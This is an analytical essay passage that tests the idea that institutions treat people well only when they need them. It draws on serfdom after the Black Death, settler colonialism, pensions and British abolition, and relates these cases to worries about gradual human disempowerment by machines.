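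In Domar's argument, landowners take people's freedom when their labor is valuable and give it back when it is cheap, which reverses part of the dependence premise. If machines made human labor nearly worthless, nobody would have much reason to force people to work. Forecasts of disempowerment rarely mention this benefit, though the freed serfs Domar describes gained little besides their freedom.

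Domar admits that his theory doesn't explain what the government does, although that determines whether landowners get serfs. He concedes that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, partly because the American North had free land without serfdom, and because the Russian state imposed serfdom in Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when there may have been no free land left there.

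### After the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed about 40 percent of its people and left the land intact. By Domar's argument, landowners should have responded by placing tighter restrictions on the survivors.

In England, a royal ordinance of 1349 and Parliament's Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages usual before the plague. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that real wages (pay adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 percent in the first two years, partly because prices soared. The wage laws worked well in the 1350s but became less effective over time. Every landlord gained if the others obeyed, but if he obeyed too, his crops might rot for lack of workers. So landlords quietly paid more, and by 1400 real wages had risen greatly.

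Serfdom declined too. About 2 million people in England, half the population, were serfs in 1300, compared with around a million in 1400 and only a few thousand in 1500. Rebels demanded an end to serfdom in 1381, and Richard II promised it but withdrew the promise within weeks. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 manors and found, according to a summary by Jedwab and his co-authors, that serfs mostly became free by moving away rather than through resistance or their lords' generosity.

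Of the cases in this section, these farmworkers best support the dependence premise. Landlords needed them more after the plague and treated them better, despite a law designed to prevent it. But their treatment also improved because they could leave for another manor or a town, and employers could not keep their agreement not to compete for them.

In much of eastern Europe, peasants became less free. Bohemian landlords demanded more unpaid labor in the half century after 1350, and between 1450 and 1500 the Bohemian crown and parliament passed laws restricting peasants' movement. Across the region, serfdom appeared or became harsher mainly after 1500, a century and a half after the plague, so the plague was at most a distant cause. Western demand for eastern grain probably contributed by making forced labor more profitable. Some rulers also relied on nobles to fight for them and could not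 risk offending them.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining what followed the Black Death. He considered whether English landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but wool exports had fallen, so he turned to a political explanation. Landlords had lost different numbers of workers, and those who had lost the most would have wanted peasants to be free to come and work for them.

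### When scarcity leads to force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how a labor shortage can lead landlords to use either more or less coercion. The landlord in their model can offer pay, use threats, or both. Threats make it worse for the worker to refuse, so he accepts less, but guards and weapons cost money. The landlord gains most from threats when he wants a lot of work from each person. He wants more work when the product sells for more, and less when workers have good offers elsewhere, because he then has to pay more to get it.

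A shortage of workers raises both the price of what they produce and what they could earn elsewhere. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the shortage leads to more coercion only if the price effect is larger.

| | Value of the work to the lord | What the worker could earn elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After it, near growing towns | 140 | 120 | 20 |
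| After it, far from any town | 140 | 70 | 70 |

The workers are equally valuable to both lords, but the lord near the towns uses less force than before and the remote lord uses more. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns than the west, so its serfs resembled the workers in the last row.

The evidence partly supports a link between scarce labor and serfdom. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) note that historians comparing whole countries have found no clear link. Laws and rulers differ too much between countries, so the three compared villages within Bohemia, using a 1757 tax register. Villages with more land per worker owed their landlords more forced labor. The effect was moderate, and larger when the researchers also counted the work of the serfs' animals. An earlier version by Klein and Ogilvie (2017) covered 11,349 villages and found some support for the idea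 that weak towns helped keep eastern serfdom strong.

*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) examines how three plagues in Estonia between 1605 and 1712 affected the labor that landlords demanded from serfs. The last plague, together with a war, cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Deaths varied widely between manors, for reasons that seem unrelated to how landlords had behaved before. Where more serfs died, landlords demanded more labor from the survivors, especially if the survivors had nowhere else to go. The German-speaking elite, whose members helped one another recover runaways, controlled access to the towns.

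Both studies look at places where the law already tied peasants to their lords. They show that landlords pressed these peasants harder when workers were scarce. They don't show that a labor shortage would lead a free society to start enslaving people. The example of England in 1351 suggests that such a society might try to do so and fail.

Freedom also did little for serfs who had no alternative to working for their landlords. The Estonian landowners themselves voted to abolish serfdom between 1816 and 1819. They kept the land, evicted many peasants and went on collecting labor dues for another generation. Raster reports that living standards fell over the following decades.

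### People in the way

Domar's landlords wanted people to work their land, but colonists often wanted land and had no use for the people who lived there. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe based a theory on this difference, set out most influentially in "Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native" (2006). In some colonies, a few officials, soldiers and merchants lived off the labor of the people they ruled, as the British did in India. In what Wolfe calls settler colonies, newcomers came to stay and wanted the land itself. He argues that they therefore tried to remove the inhabitants, by killing them, driving them out or absorbing them until nobody was left with a claim.

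Both attitudes existed in Georgia in the 1830s. The Cherokee there had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned slaves. Wolfe argues that this made their position worse, because settled farmers were likely to stay. In 1830 Congress narrowly passed a law to move Native peoples west of the Mississippi. Two years later the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up some 16,000 Cherokee, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey.

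White Georgians took the land, and many brought slaves to grow cotton. The state's enslaved population rose from about 218,000 in 1830 to 462,000 in 1860. Planters whipped enslaved people and sold their children, but they had a financial reason to keep them alive, because each was worth hundreds of dollars. Wolfe connects this with how Americans defined race. The child of an enslaved mother was a slave whoever the father was, and Americans came to count almost anyone with a known Black ancestor as Black, which enlarged the group whose labor owners wanted. But officials measured Native ancestry in fractions, so after enough mixed marriages a family no longer counted as Native and lost its claims.

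Slaveholders kept people alive because they needed their labor, but gave them nothing else that makes a life good. The Cherokee lost their homes because white Georgians didn't need them and wanted their land. When people are not needed and own nothing valuable, governments sometimes leave them alone. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to the Cherokee case, since machines and people would both need land and energy.

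One of historians' objections to Wolfe is that colonists often did need Native people, at least for a time. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French and British officials in the Great Lakes region needed Native hunters for furs and Native warriors as allies, and so had to negotiate with them and respect many of their customs for more than a century. That ended after the War of 1812, when the United States no longer faced a rival empire there. White's account fits the dependence premise unusually well, because the treatment of Native people worsened soon after the need for them ended.

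Robin D. G. Kelley objects that Wolfe's scheme leaves out much of Africa. White settlers in South Africa took most of the land but also depended on African miners, servants and farmhands, so they confined Africans to small reserves and let them out to work under pass laws. The settlers' need for labor made total expulsion impossible, but it didn't lead them to treat Africans decently.

Northern Australia is harder to fit into either Wolfe's theory or the premise. Cattle stations there depended on Aboriginal workers, whom they paid very little, often partly in rations. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen walked off Wave Hill station, and the same year a federal tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen must get equal wages from the end of 1968. Many stations then dismissed their workers and expelled the families, though historians disagree about whether the wage ruling or helicopters and better fencing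 did more to cause this. People who had lived and worked on their own country ended up in camps at the edges of towns, as the premise predicts for people who stop being useful. But Aboriginal people won their strongest legal protection after the cattle industry had largely stopped needing them, when the Australian parliament passed a land rights law in 1976. They now own about half of the Northern Territory.

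### Help for people who can't pay it back

Pensions are the largest example of governments looking after people whose work they don't need. Britain began paying them in 1909, giving poor people over 70 up to five shillings a week out of ordinary taxes. Most of the first recipients were women, who could not vote in national elections. Rich countries now spend an average of about 8 percent of national output on public pensions, and Italy spends about twice that. Many rich countries also pay for the lifelong care of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who may never earn a wage, join an army or cast a vote.

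Britain's campaign against the slave trade served foreigners whom Britain had profited from enslaving. In 1807, when British ships carried more slaves than any other country's and British colonies grew over half of the world's sugar, Parliament banned the trade. Britain then spent 60 years trying to make other countries stop. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the campaign at its height occupied more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet, and its patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. They were a small part of the traffic, which still took an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The biggest drop came when Brazil, under British pressure, enforced a ban in 1850.

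Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, they note that rich countries spent 0.23 percent of their income on foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that had to be spent in the donor country.

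Kaufmann and Pape's total of 1.78 percent a year may overstate the loss. About three quarters of it is business that British traders, shippers and manufacturers gave up, and some of them presumably found other business. The navy, the diplomacy and the courts cost 0.05 percent a year, and the £20 million that Parliament paid to compensate slave owners cost 0.09. The listed items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the item for reduced exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total to avoid counting it twice. Even half their estimate would be a very large sum to spend on people who had no way to make Britain spend it.

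"Well treated" also needs qualifying. British officials apprenticed many of the Africans they freed to employers for years, or enlisted them in the army. When Parliament ended slavery in the colonies in 1833, it compensated the owners, and the former slaves had to work for them as "apprentices" until 1838. Kaufmann and Pape describe the abolitionists' plans for Africans as closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for equals.

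British planters needed slaves very much. This case is awkward for the dependence premise because the planters' need was an argument for keeping the slaves in slavery, and Parliament overruled it. The need also did not protect the slaves while the law let planters use force. Abolitionists had hoped that planters would look after their slaves better once they could no longer buy new ones from Africa, but Kaufmann and Pape report that conditions did not improve.

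### Were they protected by people who were needed?

A defender of the dependence premise can reply that none of these people were on their own. Pensioners have children who work, and who would have to support them if the state did not. Workers also expect to grow old, so a pension is partly deferred pay. Disabled people have parents and siblings who vote. In 1971 an association of parents in Pennsylvania sued the state for excluding children with intellectual disabilities from its schools, and their success helped bring about a national law in 1975.

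For the slave trade, much of the reply comes from Kaufmann and Pape's own work. The abolition movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. In the 1790s and early 1800s, only about 30 members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 largely because the conservatives who ran the country wanted to look responsive to the public and found this reform easier to concede than a wider vote. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies in 1833.

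Parliament listened to the abolitionists because politicians needed the Dissenters. This does not explain why the Dissenters cared about enslaved Africans, whom they did not need and who had no leverage. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the Dissenters' zeal mainly to religion. Dissenters saw slavery as part of the corruption of the church and aristocracy that ruled over them, and feared that God would punish England for it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

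Such caring is often weak. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* stresses the gap between holding an ideal and feeling compelled to act on it. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified and did nothing. For eleven years Britons paid higher sugar prices to keep out slave-grown sugar, at a cost of around £5 million a year, but in 1846 they gave up and let it in on equal terms. However, Parliament refused to withdraw the navy's African squadron in 1850.

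If need explains good treatment indirectly, through relatives and voters, then people without relatives or voters to support them should be treated much worse than people with both. Foreigners are one test. Rich countries spend about 8 percent of their output on their own pensioners but a fraction of 1 percent on aid to far poorer people abroad. In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency within about five months, while no president has tried to close Social Security, the American pension system. This comparison supports the indirect explanation, although taxpayers may also care more about people close to them.

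If governments paid pensions to win the votes of old people and their children, democracies should spend more on them than dictatorships. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent about as much on pensions as other countries with similar incomes and numbers of old people. This is evidence against the voting explanation, but a dictator may still want to please pensioners' adult children, who work, much as the sultan of Oman may have built clinics to keep the country quiet.

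The Nazi murder of disabled people gives some support to both readings. From 1940 the government gassed more than 70,000 disabled and mentally ill Germans, whom its propaganda had portrayed as a burden on the nation. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that a state that could kill unproductive people could also kill old people and soldiers who came home crippled. Three weeks later Hitler halted the gassing. He may have given way because the regime needed those soldiers and their families. But the regime had also nearly reached the number it had planned to kill, and doctors went on murdering patients with drugs and starvation. In occupied Poland, where the regime did not care what the families thought, the SS had been shooting patients since 1939, and there was no such halt.

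Better evidence would come from people who differ only in whether someone with influence cares about them. Researchers could compare the care given to disabled adults with and without living relatives, in the same institutions and at the same cost, and do the same for old people with and without children. If people without relatives did nearly as well, law and conscience would be providing most of the protection. A large gap would mean that protection comes mostly from families, who could lose their influence if employers and governments stopped needing them.

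### Necessary or sufficient

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Landlords and planters held workers in bondage because they needed them so badly. After the Black Death, English workers gained from being needed because they could leave and their employers could not stop bidding for them. Where employers or the state kept workers from leaving, scarcity often made workers' lives harder. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that rulers have abused people they needed, but they say little in their account of implicit alignment about the freedom to leave, which workers can lose long before machines can do their jobs. Employers who agree not to hire one another's staff already limit that freedom.

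Institutions also sometimes serve groups they do not need. For more than a century, through depressions and wars, governments have supported people who could offer nothing in return. Aboriginal Australians gained land rights, and British women won the vote, without becoming more useful to the people who granted these rights. These cases refute the claim that institutions serve each person only because they need that person.

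These cases don't refute the version of the argument that matters most for *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which everyone loses their usefulness at once. In each case where people whom nobody needed got help, the taxpayers, voters and officials who insisted on it were useful to the economy or the state. The Dissenters could make Parliament act because politicians wanted their votes. If nobody needed the Dissenters of the future, they might care just as much about strangers but have no way to make a government listen. The abolitionists showed that some people will give up a great deal for others who can do nothing for them, but it is unclear whether the people who control the machines would do the same.
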